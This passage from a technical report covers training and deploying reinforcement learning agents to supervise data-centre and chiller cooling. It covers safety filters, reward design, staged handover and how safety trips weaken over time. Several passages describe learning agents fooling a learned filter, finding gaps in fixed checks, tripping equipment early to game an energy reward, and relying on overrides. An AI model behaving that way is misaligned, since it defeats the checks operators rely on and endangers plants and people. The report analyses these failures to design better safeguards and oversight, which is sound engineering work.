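An agent that adapts to overrides may learn to stay away from the limit, or it may learn to get around the check. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent found inputs that fooled a learned filter. A few lines of fixed code are harder to fool than a learned filter, but an agent can still find a gap in them.

Which action to store also depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose every stored action, so they should normally store the command. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that something else chose, so they can also store the executed action. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes how off-policy algorithms can also simulate the rejected command and store its predicted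 result. The agent then learns why the command was dangerous without executing it.

### Simulating the lower layers

On site, an agent's commands pass through regulating loops, limits and trips, so the simulator it trains on needs to include these as well as the pipes and compressors. Otherwise, the agent learns to run a plant that behaves differently from the real one.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of training an agent without its safety filter. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight while the filter changed unsafe commands as little as possible. Agents trained without the filter scored an average of 222 out of 250 when they flew without it, and 200 when the researchers switched it on. Some loss was unavoidable because the permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure-eight. But agents trained with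 the filter and a penalty for each correction scored 214 under the same limits.

The team then flew a real drone using a setup much like a supervisory agent's. The agent chose target angles, and a PID controller inside the drone moved the motors to reach them. The training simulator reproduced the drone's internal software and randomly varied its dynamics and sensor noise. In five flights, agents trained with the filter scored up to 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for agents trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for breaking limits. Agents trained with only the penalty scored 312, so the filter itself added little to the final score, but it did reduce violations during training from 14% of steps to 6%.

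Trips need particular care because many simulators end an episode when one occurs. Suppose the reward is minus the energy used, as it was for Luo and colleagues, and a chiller uses 10 units per step. A normal episode of 100 steps scores −1,000, while an episode that ends in a trip after five steps scores −50. The agent will learn to trip the chiller as early as possible. Hamilton and colleagues avoided this problem in a pendulum-balancing task by adding 5 points to every step, which made most rewards positive. For a plant, it is more realistic to let the simulation continue through the shutdown and restart, and to penalize the agent for the lost cooling.

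The simulator should also include rate limits, restart timers and the delays in each loop. Technicians change some of these settings over a plant's life, so it makes sense to vary them during training.

### How an agent comes to rely on overrides

Below 5 °C, the reward in the chiller example does not depend on the command at all. If $a$ is the command and $R$ the reward for the setpoint that reaches the chiller, then

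$$\frac{d}{da}\,R\big(\max(a, 5)\big) = 0 \quad \text{for } a < 5.$$

Most training algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the expected reward. Here the slope is zero, so it gives the agent no direction back to the permitted range. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing, where many unsafe commands lead to the same safe one and earn the same reward.

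They compared two places to put a filter that picks the nearest safe command. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent has to learn its effect from experience. If it is the last step of the policy, the training software can calculate its effect exactly, but the calculated slope is zero in the blocked direction. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was in the policy. With suitable penalties added, that placement matched or beat putting the filter in the environment in a range of tasks. A supervisory agent's limits run on someone else's controller, so treating the filter as part of the environment is usually the natural choice.

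Aliasing explains why an agent may not learn to avoid overrides. It can also have a positive incentive to cause them. Suppose that running closer to a limit saves $g$ points per step but triggers an override with probability $p$, and that each override costs the agent $c$ points. Running close to the limit pays whenever

$$g > p\,c.$$

If the safety layer absorbs all the consequences of recklessness, the override penalty $c$ is zero and the agent always gains by being reckless. The rarer the overrides, the larger the penalty must be. If recklessness saves 2 points per step and triggers an override once in 100 steps, $c$ must exceed 200 to deter it. The penalty should reflect the full harm of an override, including lost production, wear and the chance that the protection fails when needed.

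*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce the best performance an agent can reach within the safety limits. This result applies to the agent and the filter together, so the agent can perform as well as possible and still send commands that the filter has to correct. Because these commands raise the demand rate in operation, engineers should record how often overrides occur as well as the total reward.

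### The failsafe and reward in the CIRCLES project

The first CIRCLES agent commanded accelerations between −3 and 1.5 m/s² and trained in a simulator that included its failsafe. The failsafe replaced the agent's command with −3 m/s² whenever a modified time to collision fell to 6 seconds or less.

Ordinary time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the gap is not closing, so the time is infinite even when the cars are one metre apart. Jang and colleagues therefore exaggerated the speed of the agent's car. With $v$ for its speed and $v_{\text{lead}}$ for the speed of the car ahead, they used a closing speed of

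$$\Delta v = \left(1 + \tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{\text{lead}},$$

and the failsafe braked when the gap $h$ was no more than $h_{\min} = 6\,\Delta v$. At 30 m/s for both cars, $\Delta v$ is $34 + 1 - 30 = 5$ m/s, so the minimum gap is 30 metres, or one second of travel.

A second rule made the car accelerate at 1.5 m/s² when the gap exceeded $h_{\max}$, the longer of 120 metres and six seconds of travel. Without some limit on large gaps, the agent could have saved the most fuel by stopping in the road. The agent's inputs included both thresholds, so its actions could depend on how close it was to an override.

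The reward at each step was

$$r = -\frac{c_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i \;-\; c_2\,a_{\text{out}}^2 \;-\; c_3\,\mathbf{1}\big[h \notin [h_{\min}, h_{\max}]\big] \;-\; c_4\,\frac{h}{v}\,\mathbf{1}\big[h > 10,\ v > 1\big].$$

Here $E_i$ is the fuel used by vehicle $i$, where the vehicles are the agent's car and the human-driven cars behind it, and $a_{\text{out}}$ is the acceleration after any override. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise, and $c_1$ to $c_4$ are weights. The third term penalizes the agent for relying on the overrides, and the last discourages long following times.

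The second term also helps because it uses the executed acceleration. Forced braking at −3 m/s² incurs a penalty of $9c_2$ per step, whereas braking early at −1 m/s² incurs only $c_2$. Both terms therefore encourage the agent to slow down before the failsafe acts. Once the gap is below the minimum, however, a request for full acceleration leads to the same braking and the same reward as a request to brake. The agent therefore learns from the penalty to stay out of this region, but it gets no signal about what to request there.

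In simulation, the agent usually kept larger gaps than the failsafe required, while the model of human driving stayed close to the minimum. The penalty should have this effect, but the agent also smooths traffic by keeping larger gaps.

An agent that had learned to depend on the failsafe would have had fairly weak protection. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². If it is following 30 metres behind another car at the same speed, it will hit that car when the driver ahead brakes to a standstill at more than 3.75 m/s², which is well short of an emergency stop. Jang and colleagues describe the failsafe as a soft constraint for training, and they relied on other failsafes in the real cars.

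### Experiments with safety layers during training

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods kept the system within its limits throughout training, while the unprotected agents still broke limits after their performance had levelled off.

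On the drone task, replacing an unsafe command with a randomly chosen safe one gave the highest average reward. Projection, which picks the nearest safe command, did much worse when the software stored only the original command, as expected from the aliasing argument. It also often takes the system to the edge of its safe region, where few safe commands remain for the next step.

Penalising corrections gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Storing the executed command helped projection but harmed replacement, probably because a random replacement differs more from anything the policy would have chosen. The harm was clearest with PPO. These results come from small systems. Random setpoints would be a strange choice for a chemical plant, but a fixed failsafe action combined with a penalty suits a plant much better and was also among the best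 methods.

The size of the penalty matters. In the simulated figure-eight by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the penalty was a weight multiplied by the squared size of the correction. They trained five agents for each setting and tested them with and without the filter:

| Training | Average score with filter | Average score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
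| No filter, best penalty for broken limits | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

Agents trained with penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 perform almost the same with the filter on, but those trained with 0.1 and 1 can barely fly the course without it. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 removed most of the agents' dependence on the filter and halved the rate at which their commands changed. It lowered performance by about 3 points, which is less than the variation between tests. All the agents still broke limits without the filter, so a large penalty can't replace it. Training with the filter took about five times as long per step, though the agents needed fewer steps.

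Hamilton and colleagues ran a larger test of dependence. They trained 880 agents on the pendulum and on two versions of a spacecraft docking task, in which the safety layer enforced speed limits. The results below are for PPO with a Simplex-style backup:

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with safety layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| | Yes | 100% | 100% |
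| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence varied with the task and the random seed, so two agents with identical settings could differ. The penalty reduced dependence in two dimensions but did not remove it. The penalty was only 0.001 points per overridden step, compared with 1 point for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues did not test other sizes.

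Overall, they recommend training without a safety layer and penalising violations, unless training itself has to be safe. They based this on a ranking of agents by performance without the layer, which suits a spacecraft that will fly without one. A supervisory agent will always have protections beneath it, so it is better judged on high performance and few overrides with the layer on. Their warning about earlier research applies under either criterion. When they repeated published comparisons, giving every method the same starting conditions and tuning effort, almost all the reported advantages of the safe methods disappeared.

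The more recent *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports contrary results. Its agents balanced a pendulum, balanced a pole on a cart and flew a drone while choosing how long to wait between commands, since longer waits reduce communication. Without the safety layer and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on the cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 on the drone. The cart and drone also strayed further from their targets. The experiment removed the layer and the penalty together, so it cannot separate their effects.

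In another version of the pendulum task, the agent could not choose its waiting time, and the safety layer overrode it on 80.6% of steps, so the system behaved much like a conventional controller. A score from such a run mostly measures the backup controller's performance, which is another reason to publish override rates alongside scores.

### Testing the lower layer on its own

A learned upper layer can also hide faults in the controllers beneath it by compensating for them, much as the agent in the trials by Luo and colleagues compensated for the disagreement between two sensors. This can leave the agent little room for further adjustment. If the chiller's loop leaves the water 2 °C warmer than the setpoint, an agent that needs 7 °C water must already request 5 °C, the lowest setpoint the limit logic accepts. The fault doesn't show in the temperature records until the building needs colder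 water.

The remedy is to test the loop without the agent before training. Engineers can hold the setpoint at several values across the permitted range, then apply the fastest permitted changes and the expected disturbances. At each stage they record the remaining error, the overshoot and the settling time. The 2 °C fault would appear at the first setpoint. They can then compare the agent with a fixed setpoint in simulation, once above the faulty loop and once above a repaired one. If the agent has a large advantage only above the faulty loop, repairing the loop is probably the better choice.

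The problem is harder when both layers learn. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) trained robots with an upper policy that chose intermediate targets and a lower policy that moved towards them. The upper policy could choose a safe target that the lower one could not reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. The lower policy could also break a limit on the way to a safe target, for example by accelerating too hard, so a collision alone would not show which policy was at fault.

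Gorbov and colleagues gave each level its own safety assessment. One learned model estimated whether a target was safe, and another predicted the next few movements towards it. Their method had higher success rates than earlier ones on long navigation and manipulation tasks and stayed within its safety budget. However, that budget allows a certain total of violations per run, and the method began by taking 30,000 random steps to train its models, neither of which would be acceptable on a working plant. A supervisory agent above fixed controllers has an advantage here because engineers can test the controllers without the agent and keep them unchanged while it learns.

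## Introducing the agent on live equipment

Training shows only how an agent behaves in a simulator or on old records. In a live plant, sensors fail, networks drop messages and staff change settings, so engineers usually hand over control in stages. The table combines practices from several deployments.

| Stage | Where the agent's commands go | Test for moving on | What the stage cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
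| Silent running | To a log | Commands arrive on time and pass every check, and engineers can explain the largest disagreements with the old controller | The effect of the commands |
| Advice | To an operator, who enters or rejects them | Measured results match the agent's predictions, and operators rarely find good reasons to reject its advice | The advice that operators reject |
| Narrow control | To the existing controllers, within a small range or for part of the equipment | Limit violations are no more common than under the old controller, overrides are rare, and every handover drill works | Behaviour outside the narrow range |
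| Wider control | To the existing controllers, with one limit relaxed at a time | The agent passes the same tests again after each change | Weather and faults that have not yet occurred |

If the agent fails a test, or if someone substantially changes the plant, it should go back at least one stage.

### Silent running and advice

*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulator based on the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer, comes with a plan for moving agents to real data centres. In the plan's shadow mode, the agent calculates commands from live sensor data, but operators only compare these with the existing system's commands. The agent then controls a non-critical part of the equipment under supervision.

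Silent running mainly tests the data and the software. Luo and colleagues examined the records from their first site and found missing values, impossible readings, sensors stuck at one value and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. Similar faults appeared during live control, and the team noticed some only by watching the agent closely or after it had lost control of the plant. A checklist from the first site made the second much quicker to prepare. Data problems seem to be common. In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2026), a data-centre research and certification company, three in four equipment and service vendors had customers who hesitated to use AI products because they worried about data quality.

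Timing needs testing too. Luo and colleagues' agent acted every five minutes and had to decide within a minute of receiving new measurements.

During silent running, each proposal should start from the setpoint actually in force. Suppose the old controller holds the water at 44 °F and the agent may raise the setpoint by 0.5 °F per step. If the software lets the agent continue from its own last proposal, an hour later it may be proposing 50 °F while the plant is still at 44 °F, and the log will contain proposals based on setpoints the plant never used.

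At the advice stage, some of the agent's commands reach the equipment for the first time, so engineers can compare its predictions with real results, but only for the advice that operators accept. If operators reject the most extreme tenth of the agent's proposals, good results from the rest are weak evidence of what would happen if the agent could act on all of them. Operators should therefore record why they reject a proposal.

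Operators also need enough time to think. An agent that sends 12 settings every five minutes produces 3,456 settings a day, far more than anyone can review carefully. It makes sense to limit this stage to slower decisions, or to show operators only the important changes.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that gives the reviewer more information. It uses a digital twin, a simulator that continually updates itself with measurements from the plant. Several trained agents propose commands, and the software simulates each one, moves any unsafe command to the nearest safe one and selects the best. An expert can then look at the simulated result and approve the command, change it or choose a more cautious one. Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure partly because operators are losing confidence in AI. In surveys they cite, the share of respondents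 who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

However, the expert's check can miss errors in the digital twin, because the agents train on the same twin that later tests their commands. If the twin underestimates how quickly a room heats up, the agents will learn to cut the cooling too far, and the forecast shown to the expert will make those cuts look safe. Comparing the forecasts with measurements from the plant can reveal such an error.

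### Google's data centres

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a large-scale example of the advice stage at Google, in which a system recommended settings to data centre staff. One group of neural networks, trained on past sensor data, predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check whether a recommendation would break an operating limit.

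In a live test, PUE dropped when staff turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Evans and Gao report a 40% reduction in cooling energy and a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in overhead would bring PUE down to 1.17 and lower the building's total electricity use by 2.5%. The same saving can therefore be reported as 40% of cooling energy, 15% of overhead or 2.5% of total electricity use.

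Operators learned from the recommendations that, for example, spreading the cooling load over more machines could save energy. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether the system could do it without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy many possible actions would use, and sent the site the permitted action with the lowest predicted use.

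Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them act before a command takes effect:

1. The software discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions.
2. It checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks it again against its own limits.

Two watch the system while it runs:

3. Software continuously monitors whether the system is keeping within its safety constraints.
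4. The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication.

The other four take control away from the AI:

5. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state.
6. The transfer is gradual, to prevent sudden changes.
7. The site's ordinary rules are available as a backup.
8. A human can override the AI at any time.

Of the eight protections, monitoring, failover, gradual transfer and the backup rules are largely steps in one sequence, so if the monitor misses a problem, the automatic transfer never starts. The local check is probably the most valuable protection, because it can still reject a command when the cloud software is faulty. It also leaves the operators in charge of the limits.

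Google restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later. At launch, the energy needed per unit of cooling was about 12% below its historical level. Nine months later it was about 30% below, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data. But the weather also changed over those months, and the system discovered how to use cold winter conditions to make colder water, so the two percentages do not isolate the effect of learning.

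Researchers disagree about whether this system used reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term, but the trade magazine Electronics Cooling does in *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Googles Data Center Cooling* (2018). In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) will not count the system as reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source showing that it was more than predictive control. Yet Rawat does count the system that Luo and colleagues tested with Trane, and Luo and colleagues describe its core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

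The disagreement is possible because both methods can choose an action in the same way:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \in A_t} \hat{E}(s_t, a),$$

where $A_t$ contains the permitted actions and $\hat{E}$ predicts the energy each would use from state $s_t$. In predictive control, $\hat{E}$ comes from a model of the plant. In reinforcement learning, it estimates the long-run result of an action under the current policy, and the agent improves by acting, recording the results and retraining. Luo and colleagues did this every day. Their account makes it likely that Google's earlier system also used reinforcement learning, but "similar" leaves some room for doubt. The label makes no difference to the local checks, which work the same way whatever produced the command. It does matter to anyone who cites Google's results as evidence for reinforcement learning.

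### Handover, lost communication and authority

When control passes from one supervisor to another, the setpoint can jump. Suppose the agent has been requesting water at 48 °F and the old rules specify 42 °F. An immediate change could drive the compressors to full power and start another chiller. Control engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the new supervisor starts from the current setpoint and moves gradually to its own. At 0.5 °F every five minutes, the change takes an hour. That is too long if the transfer happens because the servers are overheating, so the handover needs a faster rate for emergencies.

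The old controller's memory also has to stay current while the agent is in control. Any integral term in it will accumulate error for as long as the controller's output has no effect. If its timers haven't recorded that the agent stopped a chiller ten minutes ago, the controller may restart the chiller at once and break the two-hour rule against frequent switching.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) smoothed their agent's commands by averaging its latest output with the previous four. With commands five minutes apart, a new setting takes 20 minutes to take full effect. An engineer using this method should fill the four earlier values with the equipment's actual settings before the agent takes over. Otherwise the first averages will include commands that never reached the equipment.

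If the agent runs in the cloud, a broken connection can leave the plant following an old command. The usual remedy is a watchdog, a timer on the local controller that returns control to the old program when no new command arrives. If the agent normally sends a command every five minutes, the timer might allow two missed messages. The last setpoint then has to be safe for about ten minutes plus the handover time. The timer needs to run on a different computer from the agent, because a crash on a shared one would stop both.

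A watchdog does not catch an agent that keeps sending commands based on old data. Luo and colleagues' software filled short gaps in a sensor's readings with an earlier value if it fell within a set period. This keeps the agent from losing control because of one lost message, but if the period is too long, the agent can act on an outdated temperature while its commands still arrive on time. A stuck sensor is harder to detect because each reading carries a new time stamp. The local system should therefore check the age of both commands and measurements, and whether the measurements change.

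It should be easier to remove the agent than to reinstate it. In the trials with Trane, the old control rules ran the plant by default. The agent could send recommendations, but the building management system accepted them only after its operator flipped a switch. Either the AI team or Trane could remove the agent if they were uncomfortable with what it was doing, but only Trane could then give control back to it.

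Operators also need to know that they may stop the agent without permission, unlike those at Yokogawa's plant who phoned a colleague first. A sensible rule is to let anyone on shift return the plant to the old controller, but to let only a named person reinstate the agent, after finding out why it was stopped. Staff should practise the handover before the agent first takes control and regularly afterwards.

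### The trials with Trane

Luo and colleagues began with less than a year of records from plants run by fixed rules. They collected only about 300 new samples a day, and the building managers expected the agent to perform as well as those rules within a few weeks.

The old records were misleading because the rules had made the same choices again and again. Suppose a plant's power use $P$ depends on the building's cooling load $L$ and the water setpoint $T$:

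$$P = f(L) + \beta\,(T - 44).$$

If the rules always chose 44 °F, the last term is zero in every record. Any value of $\beta$ then fits the records equally well, including zero, which would mean the setpoint has no effect. The agent's ten networks could all have this same error, and their disagreement would then be small, so the penalty for uncertainty would not reveal the problem.

The team found it by changing a single action and checking how the predictions changed. For example, the records showed that in one range of outdoor conditions, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons. An engineer could take a recorded moment with two chillers running, change the number to one and see whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction. With early models, the prediction did not change at all.

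Luo and colleagues eventually tested a few dozen such relationships. They combined the errors into one score, which became the main criterion for putting a new model into service. To improve the score, they cut the measurements available to the networks from 176 to 50 and used separate parts of the network for different predictions. They accepted that these changes sometimes made the model worse at predicting the old records. The tests require no live commands, so they would suit the silent-running stage well.

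The 59 constraints on the agent's actions were easier to satisfy than the 24 on later measurements. An action constraint might be

$$a_1 \le 42,$$

where $a_1$ is a chiller's setpoint in °F. The software could check this before sending a command, but its guarantee did not cover what the equipment then did, since the building management system could still alter the command.

A constraint on measurements might be

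$$\max(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) \le 45,$$

where $\theta_1$ to $\theta_n$ are the water temperatures over the next few steps. These depend on the weather, the number of people in the building and the condition of the machines, none of which the agent controls. The software could only predict the highest temperature and add a margin equal to the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions. If they predicted 44.6 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, the total of 45.1 °F would rule the action out. If all the networks were wrong in the same way, the margin would be too small.

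Constraints that are reasonable separately can leave no permissible action when they apply together. In a hypothetical example, the pumps that send water to the cooling towers must follow three rules: at least one pump must run for each running chiller, each running pump must carry at least 1,200 gallons a minute, and total flow must not exceed 3,000 gallons a minute while a pipe is under repair. With two chillers running, two pumps can meet all three rules by carrying a total of 2,400 to 3,000 gallons a minute. With three chillers running, the pumps must carry at least 3,600 gallons a minute, so no setting satisfies every rule.

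When this happened in the trials, the team traced the conflict and worked with Trane and the building managers to decide which constraints were necessary. Some limits depended on values the managers had picked, so changing a single number could create a conflict. Software can find many of these conflicts in advance by trying each combination of running equipment and operating mode, and it should repeat the search whenever someone edits a constraint.

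Each trial lasted about three months, and the agent and the old rules took turns running the plant, changing over every day. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each changeover, about 8% of the data, to reduce the influence of the previous controller. They then sorted the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and compared the two controllers within each group. The overall saving was

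$$S = \sum_b w_b\,\frac{E_b^{\text{rules}} - E_b^{\text{agent}}}{E_b^{\text{rules}}},$$

where $E_b$ is a controller's average energy use in group $b$ and $w_b$ is the share of time the plant spent in that group.

An invented example shows how much matching hours by weather can matter. In cool weather the rules use 100 kW and the agent uses 88 kW. In hot weather the rules use 200 kW and the agent uses 190 kW. By chance, 70% of the agent's hours are cool, compared with 30% of the rules' hours. The plain averages are then 118.6 kW for the agent and 170 kW for the rules, an apparent saving of 30%. The matched savings are 12% in cool weather and 5% in hot weather, which average 8.5%.

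The savings of 9% and 13% come from this matched comparison. The agent stayed within its measurement constraints about as often as the old rules did. Trane had tuned those rules before the trials, so they were a stronger baseline than the rules in an average building would be. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water for the chillers, which then needed less power. The old rules kept the setpoint for that water temperature fixed.

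Savings were larger when the weather was cool and the load low. On hot days the machines ran close to full capacity, so the agent had fewer choices. Both trials took place between seasons, so the saving over a whole year could be smaller in a hot climate. Results also improved during the trials, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from more data, cooler weather or software corrections, because they did not have time to test each change separately.

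Daily alternation also tested the handover dozens of times in each direction during three months of routine operation. If a plant runs its agent continuously, operators may discover a fault in the handover only during an emergency.

### Later deployments

Meta has used an agent to cool data centres in one region since 2021. Its buildings draw in outside air, adjust its temperature and humidity, and push it past the servers with large fans. The building management system used to calculate the airflow setpoint with a simple formula based on a few measurements, such as server load and air pressure. The agent now chooses this setpoint, while the rest of the system still conditions the air.

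Meta trained the agent on a physical simulator of the building, starting from past conditions and adding situations that had not yet occurred. During the pilot, the fans used 20% less energy on average and water use fell by 4%. Meta reports that temperatures never went outside their specified limits. Because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, a 20% energy saving needs only about 7% less air. A fairly modest change to one setpoint can therefore save a large percentage of fan energy. Meta has begun extending the system to its other existing data centres.

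The deployment by Zhan and colleagues shows how to widen an agent's authority one group of machines at a time. The agent learned entirely from past records (offline reinforcement learning) and controlled two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The records covered 20 months for one room and 15 for the other. Training penalised actions that differed too much from those in the records, to discourage the agent from trying settings for which there was little data.

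The team was restricted in what it could try in the data centre, so it compared its method with others on a separate test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Some of the other methods used little energy but let the air in front of the servers get too warm. Before letting a model control the data centre's cooling units, the team ran it on real data without applying its commands. The site's operator then let the agent control four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, later six, and finally all of them.

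Handing units to the agent in stages limits the damage from early mistakes, but it also makes the early stages easier to pass. When the agent controls four units, the others still run on their PID loops and can respond if the room gets too warm. Once the agent controls every unit, those loops no longer make up for its errors. The final step therefore needs its own test, even after a perfect record with six units.

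In the data centre, this agent set fan speeds and valve openings directly, replacing the PID loops, whereas Meta's agent was supervisory. On the test rig, it only chose a temperature setpoint. Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of the temperature limits in over 2,000 hours of operation, but that is about twelve weeks, a short time for judging rare failures.

They report savings of 14–21%, based on the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers'. The highest figures, 20% and 21%, come from runs in October and November with the agent controlling every unit. The percentages match a comparison with PID control on a day in May. In other tests, the ratio also fell when the agent took over from PID control in the autumn, with server load and water temperature roughly steady, which supports a real improvement. But the exact size of the saving is less certain than it would be if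 the agent and PID control had alternated daily.

The ratio also leaves out the chillers and pumps that supply cold water to the room. The agent tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could have shifted some of the energy use to that equipment. Zhan and colleagues checked the pump speed and water temperature before and after two handovers and found no noticeable change. This is reassuring, but the check did not measure the chillers' energy use.

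### Comparing the savings

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites. It notes that the industry still cites Google's 40% figure from 2016. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says that researchers have criticised that figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

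The deployments measured different things:

| System | Reported saving | Energy counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Up to 40% | Cooling | The same site with recommendations off |
| Google, 2018 | 12%, rising to about 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | Historical performance |
| Trials with Trane | 9% and 13% | Chiller plant | Tuned rules on alternate days, matched for weather and load |
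| Meta's pilot | 20% | Supply fans | The earlier airflow control |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | Cooling units in the server room, relative to server energy | PID loops on other days |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 4.09% | Whole cooling system | Standard rules, in simulation |

The percentages in the table apply to systems of different sizes, so the largest percentage may not be the largest saving. In one of Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, the 21% reduction was about 4 kW, less than 1% of the more than 550 kW that the servers used. The 9% saving in the first trial with Trane was for an entire chiller plant that served several university buildings.

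Simulated savings need particular caution. Zhang and colleagues' digital twin of a real data centre predicted total cooling power with an average error of 1.86%. Their best agent saved 4.09% in the twin, only about twice that error. Some of the error probably cancels out when two controllers run on the same model, but only testing them on the plant can show how much. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, notes that simplified assumptions about load tend to inflate simulated results and that some systems have performed worse in the field as conditions changed.

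More operators will soon face this problem. In the Uptime Institute's June 2026 survey, 37% of vendors already offered AI features and another 25% were developing them, with cooling among the most common uses. Newer industrial deployments, such as Yokogawa's with Aramco, control different equipment, so they do not settle the question for data centres.

A buyer can get a more useful figure by alternating the agent with the old controller on site. Suppose that daily energy use still varies by 10% (one standard deviation) after matching for weather and load. Three months of alternation give each controller about 45 days, and if the days are independent, the standard error of the difference is

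$$10\% \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{45}} \approx 2.1\%.$$

A 9% saving would be clear, but a 4% saving would be hard to tell from chance, so the buyer would need a longer trial.

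## How protections weaken while still in place

A three-month trial can measure an energy saving, but it is too short to show much about a trip that acts once in ten years. Over a longer period, a trip can lose much of its value even if no one removes it or changes its settings. The agent may make it act more often, one fault may disable both the trip and the control loop it backs up, or staff may bypass it because it keeps stopping the plant.

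### More frequent demands

Suppose a safety trip has to act 0.1 times a year on average and fails 1 time in 100. It then lets through 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 hazardous events a year, or one every thousand years. If an agent operates closer to the limit, so that the trip has to act 0.8 times a year, it lets through 0.008 events a year. That is eight times as many, although the trip is as reliable as before.

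An agent can make a safety trip necessary much more often by operating only slightly closer to its limit. Suppose a compressor's daily peak temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the trip limit is 3.45 °C above the average peak. The peak then reaches the limit about 0.1 times a year. If the agent runs the compressor 0.6 °C hotter, that rises to about 0.8 times a year. Real peaks won't follow the normal curve exactly, but demand rates often rise this steeply near a limit. An agent that has learned to rely on overrides has even less reason to stay well below the limit.

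A short trial will probably miss the change. At 0.8 demands a year, there is an 82% chance of seeing none in three months. The distance between the daily peak and the limit reveals the change much sooner because it can be measured every day. If that distance shrinks after the agent takes over, engineers can restore the old margin with fixed logic outside the agent. If they don't, they need to repeat the risk calculation with the new demand rate and, if necessary, strengthen the trip.

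Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a heater in a small refinery with a trip for low fuel gas pressure. The designers expected about one demand in 30 years. After budget cuts, staff serviced a gas filter once a year instead of once a quarter, the filter clogged more often, and the heater tripped five times in five years. Staff tested the trip regularly and its design never changed, so nobody noticed the extra risk until a safety auditor read the maintenance records. Grone, who works for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, calculates that the heater now needed a SIL 3 trip instead of SIL 1. The exact level is doubtful because Grone enters one demand a year as 0.1, but demands still rose thirtyfold, which is serious whatever the correct level.

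exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from a safety consultancy, finds that such a mismatch can push hazardous events to nearly ten times the tolerable rate even when the trip meets its specification. exida recommends that designers assume no fewer than, for example, one demand in ten years, because a plant's records cannot confirm a much lower rate.

### Above one demand a year

Multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability works only while demands are rare. A trip can break without anyone noticing, for instance because a valve sticks. If this happens at a rate $\lambda$ and staff test the trip at intervals of $T$, a fault stays hidden for $T/2$ on average. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore

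$$p = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts this formula to trips with at most one demand a year and at most two per test interval. The example trip meets both limits. With a yearly test and $\lambda = 0.02$ a year, the formula gives $p = 0.01$.

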